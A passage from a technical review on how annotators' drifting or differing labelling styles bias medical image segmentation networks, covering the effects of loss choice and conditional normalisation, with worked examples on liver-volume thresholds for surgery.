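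Software updates can also make a team's labels drift, even if the annotators' habits stay the same. If version 1 of a program draws the liver's outline 1 mm too far out, version 2 draws it correctly, and 70% of any error remains after annotators correct the masks, the team's masks shrink by about 45 ml on the day of the update. Multiple sclerosis trials also have to account for new versions of labelling software.

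### Drift by decision

Sometimes a team changes its labels on purpose. Patrick, Souhami and Kildea (2021), in *Reduction of inter-observer contouring variability in daily clinical practice*, examined 492 prostate cancer treatment plans that four oncologists at one Montreal centre made between 2009 and 2018. Each plan was for a different patient, so the study relied on averages instead of repeat outlines of the same scan. Over many plans, random errors and differences between patients largely cancel, while an oncologist's habits remain.

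One oncologist drew prostates 20% smaller than the group average and the pelvic lymph node region 38% smaller. That same oncologist drew the prostate even smaller in high-risk patients than in moderate-risk ones. This may be an example of the extra causal arrow that Castro and colleagues allow for, in which knowing the diagnosis changes the outline. The four oncologists also disagreed about how far up the lymph node region goes, and their average lengths for it ranged from 7.8 to 10.6 cm.

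The oncologists met to review these results and agreed to follow the definitions of the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American research network, more strictly. Patrick and colleagues then analysed 152 plans from the following year. The variance in the lymph node region had fallen by 44% for volume and 72% for length, because three of the four oncologists now drew it significantly larger and longer. The oncologist who had drawn smaller prostates now drew them large enough to match the others. The fourth oncologist still drew the lymph node region longer than the rest, possibly by starting one vertebra higher, but had too few plans in the second period for a firm conclusion.

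The meeting made the labels more consistent and changed what they meant. A model trained on the 492 older plans would have learned a lymph node region that is too small by the department's new definition. It would have become wrong on the day of the meeting, even though the patients and the scanner had not changed. Such a shift is easier to handle than slow drift because it has a date and a written reason.

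Patrick and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing averages from different patients, because a change in bladder or rectal filling, or in the kind of patient an oncologist treats, would look like a change in style. In liver labels, a rise in the share of patients with shrunken, scarred livers would have the same effect.

### Hiding old cases among new ones

Labelling the same image again removes that weakness, because any systematic difference between the old and new labels is then annotation shift. However, annotators may take more care if they know they are being tested, and they may reproduce their earlier label if they recognise a case. They may also work differently on old cases that arrive as a separate batch than on the daily queue.

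A team can check for drift by removing names and dates from old cases, giving them new numbers and mixing them at random into the new work. The annotator shouldn't see the earlier mask and should start from the same draft as before, or from none. The team then calculates the average signed difference between the old and new labels for the repeated cases.

Pedersen, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *The FAt Spondyloarthritis Spine Score (FASSS)*, mixed old and new cases to test a new score for fatty spots in the spines of people with an inflammatory spinal disease. Two readers scored pairs of MRI scans from 58 patients. The team discussed the scans on which the readers differed most and tightened the definitions. Two months later the readers scored the 58 old pairs again, mixed at random with 77 new ones. Pedersen and colleagues included the old pairs as a fixed set for comparison because new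 cases may be harder, which could hide an improvement. On the old pairs, the ICC between the readers rose from 0.89 to 0.96 for the first scan's score and from 0.67 to 0.83 for the change between scans.

The same data could also show whether the readers' scores had shifted, apart from whether the readers agreed. One reader's average score for the first scan rose from 15.2 in the first exercise to 22.5 in the second, and the other's rose from 14.6 to 21.1. The second averages include both old and new patients. If the readers scored the old patients as before, the new ones must have averaged about 28 and 26, nearly twice as much, although both groups came from the same cohort and had similar ages and disease duration. The new patients may really have had more fatty spots, or the tightened definitions may have led both readers to count more of them. Each reader's average for the 58 old patients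 alone would show which explanation is right.

Arjmandi and colleagues disguised their repeats by telling the oncologists to expect 30 patients when there were only 15, each shown twice under different numbers and at least two weeks apart. They left out two patients whom the oncologists might have recognised, one with a catheter and one with a very distended rectum. The patients appeared in the same order in both rounds, so fatigue late in a round would have affected the same patients each time.

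If the random error is 40 ml, relabeling 28 livers gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 30 ml. At half an hour per scan, this would take each annotator 14 hours, spread over months, and a team could keep adding repeats as routine monitoring. Repeats can only show that the labels have shifted, so deciding whether the old or the new standard is better takes other evidence.

### How little is known about livers

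There is very little direct evidence of long-run drift in liver segmentation. The two rounds in Jeltsch and colleagues' study could be as little as six weeks apart, with new instructions in between. The differences between repeat readings of donor livers in Mokry and colleagues' study may include a systematic change as well as noise. Nobody in the Dresden experiment outlined the same liver twice. Francischello, Fanni and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of annotators' experience on radiomics-based machine learning performance*, studied bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Their models' performance depended on who outlined the lesions, both for training and in use, but they compared different people, not the same person at different times.

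None of these studies followed a liver annotator for a year. The longest gap between repeat tracings was four years, but that was for one expert tracing ten scans of a structure about two thousand times smaller than the liver. It is unknown whether an experienced liver annotator's measured volumes typically shift by 5 ml or 50 ml in a year.

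## What a model learns from mixed or drifting labels

When a liver annotator's volumes shift over a year, whether by 5 ml or 50 ml, similar scans in the dataset end up with different labels. The same happens when annotators have different styles or hospitals have different rules. A network trained on such data usually gets no information about which convention each label follows, so it learns one output that fits all of them as well as possible.

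### A majority vote across scans

For every voxel, a segmentation network outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a measure of how far these numbers are from the labels. The traditional choice is cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ if the label marks the voxel and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. If a share $s$ of the labels mark voxels that look like this one, the average loss and its slope are

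$$L(p) = -s\ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-s}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope of the average loss is zero only at $p = s$, so the best output is the share of labels that include the voxel, as Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) show in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*. With $s = 0.6$, an output of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while a more confident output of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98.

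Most programs then build the mask from every voxel with an output of at least 0.5. Suppose 1,000 training scans each show a 100 ml cyst, and 600 of the labels count it as liver. If nothing in the images shows which rule applies, the network outputs 0.6 for cysts and the mask always includes the cyst. If only 450 labels count it, the output is 0.45 and the mask never includes it. The average labelled volume differs by only 15 ml between the two datasets, but the predicted volume differs by 100 ml. A team with the second dataset could make the mask include cysts by adding 120 scans from a hospital that labels them as liver, because the share would rise to 570 out of 1,120, or 51%.

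Adding up the model's outputs instead of applying the cut-off gives a fair estimate of the average volume the annotators marked. In the first dataset this is 60 ml of cyst, although no annotator would have marked that volume.

The same thing happens at the liver's edge. If a third of the scans have contours at −1 mm, a third at 0 and a third at +2 mm, the network outputs 0.67 between −1 and 0 and 0.33 between 0 and +2. The cut-off then puts the boundary at 0, so a project that never merges labels still gets the result of a majority vote, taken across different scans.

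In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) apply the earlier distinction between the true label and the recorded label to each annotator separately. Cross-entropy fits only the recorded labels, and they point out that this alone cannot separate the true label from the annotators' errors. For example, accurate outlines of a large liver and overly wide outlines of a slightly smaller one could produce the same masks, and training longer on those masks can't reveal which is the case.

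### How the Dice loss moves the cut-off

Cross-entropy gives every voxel the same weight, so a small lesion contributes little to the loss compared with the background. Many teams therefore train with the soft Dice loss, alone or together with cross-entropy. It applies the Dice formula to the network's outputs:

$$1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i y_i}$$

This changes which doubtful voxels are worth including. Let $O$ be the sum of the shares $s$ over all voxels in the mask, and let $T$ be the size of the mask plus the average size of the labels. The Dice score against the averaged labels is $2O/T$. Adding one more voxel with share $s$ raises the score if

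$$\frac{2(O+s)}{T+1} > \frac{2O}{T}, \quad\text{which means}\quad s > \frac{O}{T} = \frac{\text{Dice}}{2}.$$

The probability cut-off that maximizes Dice is half the best achievable Dice. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* for the F1 score, which has the same formula as Dice. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) extended it to segmentation in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*. For a whole liver with a best Dice of 0.97, the cut-off is 0.485, almost the same as 0.5. For a small lesion with a best Dice of 0.70, it is 0.35.

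If the labelled edge of a ball-shaped lesion lies 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 mm from the centre with equal probability, independently for each part of the surface, the average labelled volume is 0.65 ml. A probability cut-off of 0.5 puts the edge at 5 mm and gives 0.52 ml, which is 19% too small. The best Dice against these labels is 0.70, and the cut-off that maximises Dice is half that, 0.35, so it also includes the layer that 40% of the labels mark. This puts the edge at 6 mm and gives 0.90 ml, which is 39% too large.

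Nordström and colleagues calculated both kinds of mask from real expert labels, without training a network. Five experts had outlined the pelvic structures of 19 patients, and four had outlined the lung nodules in a set of 1,018 CT scans. The table shows how far the mask's volume was, on average, from the experts' average volume.

| Structure | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at half the best Dice |
|---|---|---|
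| Bladder | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| Prostate | −2.2% | −2.2% |
| Anal canal | −8.4% | +7.5% |
| Nerve and vessel bundles beside the prostate | −22.2% | +26.7% |
| Lung nodules | +0.2% | +43.2% |

With five experts, the share who mark any given point is a multiple of 20%, so the two cut-offs give the same mask unless the best Dice is 0.8 or lower. This explains why the figures for the bladder and prostate are identical. In the most extreme lung cases, the Dice-optimal mask was four times the average volume. This happens when one of four radiologists marks a nodule and the other three don't, because the mask then includes the whole nodule while the average volume is a quarter of the nodule's.

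The soft Dice loss leads to the same masks. Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*, prove that its best outputs are 0 below the Dice cut-off and 1 above it. The network's outputs therefore no longer show how divided the annotators were, and their sum doesn't give the average volume. A network trained on both losses should have a cut-off between their two cut-offs.

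The right cut-off is half the best Dice when many small parts of the label vary independently, so that the total volume hardly changes. But an annotation style usually affects a whole region at once, as when an annotator counts an entire cyst as liver. Bertels and colleagues found that the cut-off stays at 0.5 for a single all-or-nothing region. If the mask and label differ over the cyst, the Dice score is the same whichever of them includes it, so the best choice is to include or exclude the cyst, whichever matches the label more often. The 60% and 45% examples therefore keep the same outcomes under the Dice loss, provided the program calculates Dice for each scan separately.

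Some programs calculate one Dice score over a batch of scans, which mixes styles within the score and moves the cut-off back towards half the Dice. In the polycystic livers described earlier, where cysts may make up a third of the volume, the cut-off over a large batch would be 0.449, so the mask would narrowly include cysts that 45% of the labels include.

Bertels and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes with each loss. The effect was clearest in two stroke datasets, where the labels were hard to predict because experts had marked the damaged brain tissue on different images from those the network received. The table gives the average volume error after applying a cut-off of 0.5.

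| Network | Dataset with 43 cases: cross-entropy | Dataset with 43 cases: soft Dice | Dataset with 94 cases: cross-entropy | Dataset with 94 cases: soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small U-Net | −34.0 ml | +23.9 ml | −24.7 ml | +12.2 ml |
| Medium U-Net | −23.0 ml | +13.7 ml | −6.8 ml | +5.5 ml |
| Large U-Net | −13.2 ml | +2.5 ml | −6.2 ml | +6.4 ml |

The errors were in the predicted directions. Larger networks reduced them, probably because they extracted more information from the images and left fewer voxels uncertain, but in the larger dataset the improvement stopped at the medium-sized network. Training first with cross-entropy and then with soft Dice gave broadly the same volume bias. Dice-trained networks also had smaller errors on individual patients, so the choice of loss depends on whether single cases or averages matter more.

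### When the image gives the style away

The majority style prevails only if the network can't tell which style a scan's annotator used. Let $s_h$ be the share of labels from hospital $h$ that include a structure, and $P(h \mid x)$ the probability that a scan $x$ comes from that hospital. The best cross-entropy output is

$$p(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, s_h.$$

Suppose hospital A provides 600 scans and always counts vessels as liver, while hospital B provides 400 and never does. If the scans look alike, the network's output for vessels is 0.6 on all of them. If the noise texture identifies the hospital with 95% certainty, the output is 0.95 on scans that look like A's and 0.05 on scans that look like B's, so the network includes vessels only on scans that look like A's. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has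 no medical connection to it.

Such a network scores well on new scans from A and B because it reproduces each hospital's own style. But if A buys the scanner model that B uses, the link between scanner and style breaks, and the network leaves vessels out of A's masks even though A's rules haven't changed. At a third hospital, the network would apply the style of whichever training hospital has the most similar images, regardless of the third hospital's own convention.

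*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that scanners and protocols can give each hospital's images a distinctive look, and shows that shortcuts affect segmentation as well as diagnosis. Data pooled from several multiple sclerosis trials can contain the same kind of cue if each trial had its own scanners and readers. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately creates this problem in microscope images of cells. It tints one group of images and gives every tinted image a wide outline, so the tint perfectly predicts the outline style.

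The cue can also be a property of the structure being labelled. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) searched vessel masks for nearly identical image patches with different labels. The errors varied systematically with the vessel's direction, size and brightness. All three are visible in the image, so a network can learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes on the same kinds of vessel.

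Developers can instead tell the network which style each label follows. Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *That Label's Got Style* on 651 images of single cells. Each image had three detailed outlines and three wider ones, so a network could not infer a label's style from the image. The researchers trained two types of network that produce a range of plausible masks, and compared the masks' areas with those of the detailed outlines.

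| Training labels | Probabilistic U-Net | Stochastic segmentation network |
|---|---|---|
| Both styles, unmarked | +370 pixels | +716 pixels |
| Detailed outlines only | +584 pixels | +1,534 pixels |
| Both styles, with the style as an input | +43 pixels | +262 pixels |

The networks that received the style as an input came closest to the detailed outlines. But those trained only on detailed outlines drew even wider outlines than those trained on the mixture, so mixed styles can't be the only cause of the excess width. The networks trained only on detailed outlines had half as many labels, which may have made them less accurate. The spread between individual masks was also larger than most of these averages. At least in this experiment, discarding the coarser labels was worse than keeping them and recording their style.

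### Random and systematic label errors

Random errors should do little harm to a network that averages over many labels. If annotators are as likely to draw 1 mm too wide as 1 mm too narrow, the share of labels that include a given point still crosses 0.5 at the right edge. Even missed lesions hardly matter if the misses are random and rare, since the network's output for a lesion that 20% of the labels miss is still 0.8, above the 0.5 cutoff. Systematic errors, however, move the edge where the share crosses 0.5.

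Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested this in *Label noise in segmentation networks* with 7,729 MRI slices with brain tumours and 8,475 without. They distorted the tumour masks in the training data, trained four kinds of network and scored the networks against undistorted masks. For the random error, they moved the points of a 3 × 3 grid by random amounts and warped the mask to match. For the systematic errors, they shifted every mask in the same direction or cut off the left side of every tumour.

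| Change to the training masks | Fall in Dice |
|---|---|
| Random warp, points moved by about 2 pixels | none measurable |
| Random warp, points moved by about 20 pixels | 4% to 6% |
| Constant shift of 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Constant shift of 30 pixels | about 53%, but 27% for one network |
| Left side always removed | 5% to 8% |
| Random rectangle removed, sometimes very small | none |

The shift results suggest that three of the networks copied the error. For a round tumour with a radius of 35 pixels, moving a perfect mask by 5 pixels lowers Dice by 9%, and moving it by 30 pixels lowers it by 53%. The fourth network, GenSeg, also learned to turn images with tumours into healthy-looking ones. This gave it information about tumour location that didn't come from the masks, which probably explains why it resisted the largest shifts.

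The cropped masks lowered Dice much less than they would have if the networks had copied them. A network that always left out half of the tumour would lose about a third of its Dice. Vorontsov and Kadoury call the small drop surprising, but the Dice cut-off may explain it. If the network can't easily tell the left half of a tumour from the right, every tumour pixel has a share of about 0.5. The best achievable Dice is then 0.67 and the cut-off 0.33, so the network marks the whole tumour. All four networks used the soft Dice loss. With cross-entropy, the same share would have been right at the cut-off.

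The design makes random errors look less harmful than they would be with real labels. Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new random warp each time a mask was loaded, so the network was trained on many versions of the same mask. Real annotators usually label a scan once, and a network can memorise that one label with its mistakes.

*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images. The study added errors to a random subset of the training labels and trained a U-Net with cross-entropy. With random errors, any of three heart structures could be partly unlabelled, made larger or smaller, or merged with a neighbour. With systematic errors, the same error always affected the same structures, and boundary errors always made them smaller. Random errors had little effect on the final Dice, while systematic boundary errors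 and merged structures reduced it more. Overall, the network was robust to systematic errors in up to about half of the labels, which is the limit expected from a majority vote.

Islam and colleagues also tried replacing suspicious labels with the network's own averaged predictions. When 12.5% of the labels had boundary errors, this raised the Dice of the faulty masks against the originals from 0.52 to 0.87. When 50% had errors, the Dice rose only to 0.54, perhaps because the network had learned the smaller outlines itself or because the errors were too common to stand out as suspicious. This suggests that the method can't correct a style that half the labels share.

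Error rates in real datasets seem to be well below that limit. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation* (2026) used software to estimate that 8% to 13% of the labels in large CT collections from mixed sources had a Dice below 0.8. But such a count almost entirely misses systematic bias. If every liver mask in a collection were 1 mm too wide, each would score about 0.98 and none would count as poor, yet a network trained on them would learn the extra millimetre. A network can learn such a bias from a few labelled images. In *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments* (2026), a small study outside medicine, a network trained on 13 images labelled by one person reproduced that person's tendency to place particles off-centre in one direction.

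Label consistency can matter more than quantity. The review *Evolving Horizons in Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* describes an experiment by Henderson and colleagues on head and neck cancer. Models trained on a small set of outlines that strictly followed guidelines matched the test outlines better than models trained on a much larger, inconsistent set. This seems to contradict the cell experiment, where training on more labels in mixed styles worked better than training on fewer labels in one style. Which approach works better probably depends on how far apart the styles are and how many labels remain after sorting. It also depends on the test labels, since a model trained on guideline outlines has an advantage when the test outlines follow the same guidelines.

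Larger networks are unlikely to remove the effect of style. They can reduce the uncertainty that comes from failing to interpret an image, as in the stroke experiments, but a scan contains no information about whether an annotator should count a vessel as liver. A larger network may even be better at detecting which hospital a scan came from.

### Drift, pooling and updates

The share of each annotation style can stay fixed throughout a project or drift over time. Training normally shuffles the scans, so the network learns the mixture over the whole project. Under drift, that mixture may match what the annotators did only in the middle of the project.

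Suppose a team's liver outlines start 2 mm too wide and narrow steadily to the correct edge over 1,000 scans. Half of the labels lie more than 1 mm outside the edge, so the network draws 1 mm too wide. On the ball-shaped liver, that is 64 ml more than the team would mark by the end. The bias is smaller when annotators improve early. For the annotator in the earlier example, whose offset starts at 60 ml and shrinks with practice, the median offset over 1,000 livers is under 3 ml.

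A deliberate change of labelling rule changes the model's output only when the new labels are in the majority. The Montreal department that redefined its prostate treatment regions had 492 plans from before the change and 152 from the following year. If a network were trained on all 644, about 24% of the labels would follow the new definition wherever the two disagree, so the predicted masks would mostly follow the old one. Drift also tends to coincide with other changes, such as a new scanner or thinner slices. The network may learn to associate these with the recent labelling style and apply that style to scans that look recent.

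A model updated only on new labels can learn a different rule from one retrained on all the labels. Suppose 1,000 old labels leave a vessel out and 100 new ones include it. A model trained on all 1,100 labels outputs 0.09 for the vessel and leaves it out. If a team instead continues training the existing model on only the 100 new scans, the output moves towards 1. If we assume, as a simplification, that each pass through the new scans closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the output rises above 0.5 after seven passes and the model starts to include the vessel.

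Najarian, Burgon and colleagues (2024) studied such updates in *Effect of semantic distribution shift on AI knowledge retention*. They trained tumour segmentation networks in two steps, first on unmodified masks and then on altered ones. In some experiments they enlarged or shrank all the second-step masks in the same way, and in others they mixed enlarged and shrunken masks. The table shows the Dice scores for the part of the tumour that brightens after an injection of contrast agent.

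| Masks in the second step | Dice |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.81 |
| Mixture of enlarged and shrunken | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| All enlarged or all shrunken in the same way | 0.38 to 0.76 |

The result fits the majority argument, because enlarged and shrunken masks shift the edge in opposite directions and leave it close to where it was. Najarian and colleagues conclude that updates should use data from diverse sources. This helps only if the sources' biases differ in direction, since three hospitals that all draw wide masks would together move the edge outwards.

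*From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) criticises simulations of this kind because real annotation errors are irregular and concentrated at the boundary, while enlarging or shrinking a mask changes it evenly around its edge. The objection is fair for random errors but weaker for differences in annotator style. One of the Lausanne annotators consistently left a wider margin around the liver, though the difference was probably smaller than the strongest alterations in the simulation.

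The meaning of the drop in Dice depends on which standard the hospital wants. If the new masks came from a careless team, a score of 0.38 means the update damaged the model. If the hospital changed its rule on purpose, the same score against the old masks could mean the update worked.

Pretrained models are probably vulnerable to the same forgetting, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, task-specific set) also updates the model on new labels alone. Pretraining on thousands of scans may therefore offer little protection against a biased fine-tuning set, and the final model could learn where to draw the liver's edge mainly from the last hundred masks.

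## How models fail when the clinic's standard differs from the training labels

Even a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will produce masks that a clinic considers wrong if the clinic follows different rules (the deployed standard). The clearest demonstration is in multiple sclerosis, where *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) compared six clinical trials with very similar scans but different labelling software.

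### Six trials and their labels

The trials covered three forms of MS, with two trials, A and B, for each. In relapsing MS, attacks come and go. In secondary progressive MS, a steady decline follows a relapsing phase. In primary progressive MS, the decline is steady from the start.

Nichyporuk and colleagues took 390 patients from each trial and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Each trial had used about 80 scanners, so no trial was tied to a particular scanner. After identical reprocessing, scan brightness was nearly indistinguishable between trials. At the end of each trial, trained annotators had corrected brain lesion masks drafted by a company's software. Some annotators worked on several trials, and all followed similar instructions.

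The team trained a version of the widely used nnU-Net separately on each of the six trials and tested each network on all six. The table gives the Dice scores.

| Trained on | Relapsing A | Relapsing B | Secondary A | Secondary B | Primary A | Primary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsing A | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.681 | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Relapsing B | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.678 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
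| Secondary A | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| Secondary B | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Primary A | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| Primary B | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.646 | 0.742 |

On the Primary B trial, the network trained on Primary B scores 0.742 and the network trained on Relapsing A scores 0.646. The losses don't match differences in the form of the disease. The Secondary A network scores 0.785 on Relapsing B but only 0.679 on Secondary B. The Secondary B network does slightly better on Primary A than the network trained on Primary A.

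The six trials therefore fall into two groups, with Relapsing A, Relapsing B and Secondary A in one and Secondary B, Primary A and Primary B in the other. Primary B fits less neatly and may have had its own labelling procedure. According to Nichyporuk and colleagues, the main difference between the groups is the version of the labelling software. The software is probably the cause, but this is unproven because nobody labelled the same scans with both versions. MS lesions fade into normal tissue through a zone of intermediate brightness, and the two versions could place the lesion's edge at different points in that zone.

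A network trained on all six trials had six times as many training scans as the single-trial networks, yet it scored lower than they did on five of the six test sets. Its scores were 0.018 to 0.026 lower on the Relapsing A, Relapsing B and Secondary A test sets and at most 0.008 lower on the others, so the network seems to have learned a compromise closer to the Secondary B, Primary A and Primary B style. On an example scan, some large lesions were outlined wider in that style.

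A simulation on 1,000 Relapsing A patients also favoured the wide style. The team widened the lesion masks of the 34% of patients with a lesion that took up contrast agent and left the other masks unchanged. The pooled network scored 0.761 on the patients with widened masks and 0.659 on the others, even though the widened masks were the minority. This may be because the team chose the cut-off with the best Dice, which is usually below 0.5, and a lower cut-off produces wider masks.

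### Giving the network the style as an input

Nichyporuk and colleagues solved the pooling problem with conditional instance normalisation. Each layer of a segmentation network produces many channels, which are maps of how strongly some feature, such as a bright edge, appears at each place in the scan. Instance normalisation rescales each channel of each scan to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The conditional version learns a separate scale $\gamma_s$ and shift $\beta_s$ for each trial $s$:

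$$\text{CIN}(z) = \gamma_s\left(\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\right) + \beta_s$$

Here $z$ is the channel, and $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are its mean and standard deviation. Every trial starts with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, and the network learns its other weights from all the scans. Suppose a voxel at a lesion's blurred edge has the value 0.8 after rescaling, and later layers treat values above 1 as lesion. For a trial with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the voxel stays outside the mask. With a scale of 1.2 and a shift of 0.1, its value becomes 1.06 and the mask includes it.

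| Network | Relapsing A | Relapsing B | Secondary A | Secondary B | Primary A | Primary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tested trial only | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.742 |
| All trials pooled | 0.766 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Conditional, set to the tested trial | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.737 | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| Conditional, set to Relapsing A | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
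| Conditional, set to Primary B | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.664 | 0.744 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that style matters. They come from one network, with the same shared weights, tested on the same scans. Changing only the style setting lowers the score on Relapsing A from 0.787 to 0.694.

The learned numbers also show which trials have similar labels. For each layer, Nichyporuk and colleagues compared two trials $s$ and $t$ by the cosine similarity of their scales,

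$$\frac{(\gamma_s-1)\cdot(\gamma_t-1)}{|\gamma_s-1|\,|\gamma_t-1|}$$

which is 1 if both trials push the channels in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions. They did the same for the shifts. This produced the same two groups as the Dice scores, again with Primary B somewhat apart. An ordinary network trained on Relapsing A, Relapsing B and Secondary A together reached 0.792 to 0.794 on those trials, about 0.01 better than the single-trial networks. Pooling helped when the labels were compatible.

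Adapting to a new style took few training scans. The team split 1,000 scans each from the Secondary B and Relapsing A trials into training, tuning and test sets, and treated Secondary A as a new trial. On Secondary A, the conditional network scored 0.763 with the Secondary B setting and 0.806 with the Relapsing A setting. Adjusting only its scales and shifts on ten labelled Secondary A scans raised the score to 0.834. The same adjustment raised an ordinary pooled network's score from 0.774 to 0.819. However, the experiment also set aside 100 labelled scans for validation, so a clinic with only ten might do worse.

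### A constant offset

What a constant offset does to a clinical decision depends on the calculation that uses the volume. Before removing a large part of a liver, surgeons check whether the piece they leave behind, the future liver remnant, is big enough. *Induction of Robust Future Liver Remnant Hypertrophy Before Hepatectomy* gives two ways of calculating its share. One takes everything from the scan:

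$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{remnant}}}{V_{\text{liver}}-V_{\text{tumour}}}$$

The other divides the remnant by a total estimated from body surface area (BSA, in square metres):

$$V_{\text{total}} = 1267.28 \times \text{BSA} - 794.41 \text{ ml}$$

Suppose a 1,500 ml liver without a tumour would have a remnant of 420 ml, or 28.0%. If the model draws the outline 1 mm too wide and both volumes grow by 4.3%, as the ball-shaped liver does, they become 1,564 and 438 ml. The remnant is still 28.0% of the liver because both volumes have the same percentage error.

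The error from a wide outline of the remnant doesn't cancel when the remnant is divided by the estimated total liver volume. For a BSA of 1.8 m², the formula gives a total of 1,487 ml, so the remnant's share rises from 28.2% to 29.5%. An offset of 1.5 mm would bring it to 30.1%. *Liver hypertrophy techniques*, a position paper from an Italian expert group, favors the estimated total because measured totals are often lower, which can make a remnant look safer than it is. Using the estimated total removes disputes about how to outline the whole liver, but it makes the result more sensitive to a wide outline of the remnant.

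### A structure counted or dropped

Some clinics want only part of an organ outlined for radiotherapy, such as the outer lobe of a salivary gland, to limit the dose to it. In *Prior guided deep difference meta-learner for fast adaptation to stylized segmentation*, Nguyen, Balagopal and colleagues (2025) reported that their networks scored at least 85% on whole structures drawn in the training style, but only 46% to 79% against six other styles, some drawn by clinicians and some simulated.

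Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model marks a whole organ perfectly and the clinic wants only a fraction $f$ of it,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2f}{1+f}.$$

If a clinic contours only 30% of the rectum, a perfect mask of the whole rectum gets a Dice score of about 0.46. A network that scores 0.46 there may therefore find the rectum as well as before.

Commercial software can fail in the same way. In *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared a vendor's models with models of the same design that they had trained on 30 to 39 local patients per site. They tested both on scans from a Texas cancer centre, using the outlines that the centre's clinicians had approved for treatment as the reference.

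| Region | Vendor's model | Locally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Breast | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Prostate region | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The vendor's breast outline stayed further from the skin than the centre's and left out a chest muscle that the centre's included. The vendor's rectum outline included the anal canal. Chen and colleagues saw no discernible difference between the models for the spinal cord, eyes and optic nerves. If the centre's scanner had been the main problem for the vendor's models, their outlines of these organs would probably have been worse too. Still, local patients and scans may explain part of the gap.

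A model can miss small structures and still have a high Dice score. Nichyporuk and colleagues deleted all lesions of ten voxels or fewer from half of the labels in one trial and trained a conditional network on both halves. The network's F1 score for detecting small lesions was 0.784 with the setting for complete labels and 0.496 with the setting for altered labels, while Dice fell only from 0.854 to 0.850. A clinic that counts lesions would notice the difference, though it might not show up in total lesion volume.

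Inconsistent training labels can make a network miss a structure entirely. *Mask-HybridGNet* (2026) reports that nnU-Net reached a Dice score of only 0.356 for the fetal head on one ultrasound test set, and attributes this to inconsistent annotation in the training data. The paper's method always draws a closed outline, which prevents empty masks, but it would presumably draw one even where the clinic's rules call for none.

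A liver mask can also have a hole because the patients differ from those in the training data, even when the labelling rule is the same. Gross, Spektor and colleagues (2021), in *Improved performance and consistency of deep learning 3D liver segmentation*, trained two networks on MRI scans of liver cancer. The labelling rule was constant, with one student drawing all the outlines under one radiologist. The network trained only on early and intermediate cancer left large areas of dead tumour out of its masks for some livers with advanced cancer, while the network trained on all stages included them.

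### A liver remnant near the surgical limit

Suppose the 1,500 ml liver contains a 200 ml cyst in the part that the surgeon will remove. If the mask counts the cyst as liver, the 420 ml remnant is

$$\frac{420}{1500} = 28.0\%.$$

If the mask leaves the cyst out, it is

$$\frac{420}{1500-200} = 32.3\%.$$

A 30% limit lies between the two results, although the remnant itself has the same outline in both.

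Published calculations can lead to either answer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for fully automated segmentation and volumetry of Couinaud liver segments*, subtract the lesions that the surgeon plans to remove, including cysts, which would put the patient at 32.3%. *Induction of Robust Future Liver Remnant Hypertrophy Before Hepatectomy* and *CT-derived extracellular volume and liver volumetry can predict posthepatectomy liver failure* subtract only tumours. Taken literally, their formulas leave a harmless cyst in the total and give 28.0%.

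The limits also vary. *Establishing the Minimum Future Liver Remnant Volume for Safe Hepatectomy* (2026) derived its limits from 1,748 major liver operations.

| Condition of the liver | *Liver hypertrophy techniques* | *Establishing the Minimum Future Liver Remnant Volume for Safe Hepatectomy* | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 25%, or 30% without a liver function test | 30% | 20% |
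| Fatty | No separate limit | No separate limit | 30% |
| After intensive chemotherapy | 35% | No separate limit | No separate limit |
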